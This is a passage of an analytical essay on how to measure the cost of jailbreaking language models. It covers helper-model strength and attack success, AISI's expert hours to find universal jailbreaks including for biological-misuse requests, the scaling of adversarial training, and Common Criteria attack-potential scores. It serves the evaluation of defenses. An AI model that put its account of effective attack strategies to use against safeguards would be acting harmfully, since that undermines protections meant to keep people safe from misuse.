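where s is the success rate. To find the gap, they convert each model's test score a into ln(a/(1 − a)) and subtract the target's value from the helper's. The curve gives these success rates for three of the helpers they used:

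| Helper | Test score | Target scoring 60% | Target scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 15% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60% | 31% | 8% |

Counting calls would not distinguish between the three rows, and counting FLOPs would hardly distinguish between the first two, because their helpers are about the same size and need similar arithmetic per token. Controlling for the helper therefore means using the same model for every attack, not just one of similar size.

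An earlier paper reported high success rates for Crescendo, a method that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. But with the same helpers and similar budgets, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP. Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to GPT-4, the powerful helper that its developers used.

A better judge, by contrast, helped to pick out the best single prompt but barely changed the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded. An attacker who could check all 25 answers would therefore gain more from spending money on a stronger helper than on a stronger judge.

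The curve is a less reliable guide to how well a target resists attack. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to break, with an R² of 0.83, but they left out four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores would predict. In data from a public competition with human attackers, AISI found almost no relationship between capability and robustness, with an R² of 0.097. AISI attributes robustness mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards.

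Differences between the attackers may explain part of the disagreement. None of Panfilov and colleagues' helpers scored above about 62%, so the strongest targets were well ahead of them, whereas the people in the competition may have been skilled enough to break strong and weak models alike. Either way, a defense that holds against a weak helper may not hold against a better attacker.

### Hours of expert work

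For the best-defended models, the scarcest resource may be people who know how to break them. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. For requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse, they took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

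The two times measure somewhat different work. The experts broke the older model with a method that was already public but had to invent a new one for the newer model. If someone published the new method, the next attacker might again need only minutes. At $200 an hour, seven hours costs $1,400, or $1.40 per person if 1,000 people share the result.

A model can take a long time to jailbreak for one type of request and still be insecure for others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

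The hours an attack takes also depend on who does the work, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. Totals from bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, aren't comparable with one expert's seven hours to a first success, because they add up many people's hours. If 300 people each spend ten hours attacking a model, the program can report 3,000 hours of testing, even though no single person has tried for longer than ten.

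### When both sides add computing

Defenders can make an attack require more computing by using more computing themselves. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., ICML 2025) measures how the two amounts are related. The researchers trained language models to classify text, for instance to recognize spam. They then improved the models with adversarial training, which adds successful attacks, correctly labeled, to the training examples.

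A graph with logarithmic axes compared the amount of adversarial training with the computing an attack needed for a 2% success rate. The results for each model size formed a line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.6, for example, ten times as much training would force the attacker to use only about four times as much computing (10^0.6 ≈ 4). If both sides increased their computing tenfold, the attack would succeed more often than before.

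The lines for larger models were higher on the graph, so for the same amount of training computation, attackers needed more computation against larger models. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. But that is an extrapolation, and the slopes were even less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The slope shows how the two amounts grow, but not how often each side has to use that much computing. The defender trains the model once, while this attacker runs a new search for every message. In one experiment on spam, adversarial training used 0.001% of the computing that had gone into the original model. An attack that used a tenth as much computing per message as the adversarial training succeeded half the time before that training and less than 10% of the time afterward. After ten messages,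 the attacker would have used as much computing as the adversarial training did.

That helps a company whose attackers need thousands of successes, but it is less reassuring if one success is enough or if one search produces a message that works repeatedly. The experiments focused on classifiers and adversarial training, so other defenses may have different slopes.

### Adding up unlike costs

Certifiers of security products have long had to compare attacks that need different resources. The Common Criteria, an international certification standard, uses a score called attack potential. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists its five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), the European Union's version for chip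 cards, replaces window of opportunity with "access".

Evaluators score each factor, and the total places the attack in one of five categories, from Basic to Beyond High. According to FMV, the Swedish defense procurement agency, one of the lower levels of certification assures resistance only to attackers with Basic potential. An attack that needs Moderate potential or more would not count against the product. IPA, a Japanese government agency, describes attack potential as the pass/fail criterion for the vulnerability assessment.

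This system takes account of expertise and inside knowledge, which a count of FLOPs leaves out. Its weakness is that points for unlike resources have no natural exchange rate. Consider two attacks on an invented scale:

| Factor | Slow attack | Expert attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 | 0 |
| Expertise | 2 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

The totals are almost equal, but a patient amateur could carry out only the slow attack, and a well-equipped specialist with one day could carry out only the expert one. Adding the points assumes that an attacker can make up for a lack of one resource with more of another. The ranking also depends on how the scale weights each resource. If the committee that sets the scale had given time twice as many points, the slow attack would score 18 and look much harder than the expert attack.

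Published tools also let later attackers skip the work of finding an attack. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from using it, and mentions scripts published on the internet, but its final score is the sum of the two. If finding an attack scores 12 points and using it scores 3, the total of 15 describes the first attacker, even though anyone who downloads the script only has to do the part that scores 3. Reporting the two scores separately would show this difference.

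### Different questions need different resources

No single resource suits every evaluation, because evaluations have different purposes:

| Question | What to measure or limit |
|---|---|
| Which algorithm is better? | Equal FLOPs or passes, with the same helper and access |
| Can we certify this defense? | Only the limits in the stated threat model, with enough computing for success to level off |
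| How much misuse should we expect? | Money, expert hours and accounts per success, with preparation divided among its uses |

The resource that limits a real attacker matters less when the goal is to rank attack algorithms. An algorithm that needs half the computation is an improvement even if no attacker is short of computing power.

The worst-case argument for putting effectiveness first applies more strongly to certification. An evaluator can limit calls to the target if the product enforces that limit, but should consider whether an attacker could get around it by using more accounts. The evaluator should not base the certificate on a limit that exists only to keep the evaluation within budget.

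An estimate of misuse also has to consider who the attackers are. The jailbreak that took AISI's experts seven hours would disprove a claim that nobody can break the model, but the amount of misuse depends largely on how many people could do the same work and whether one of them would publish the result.
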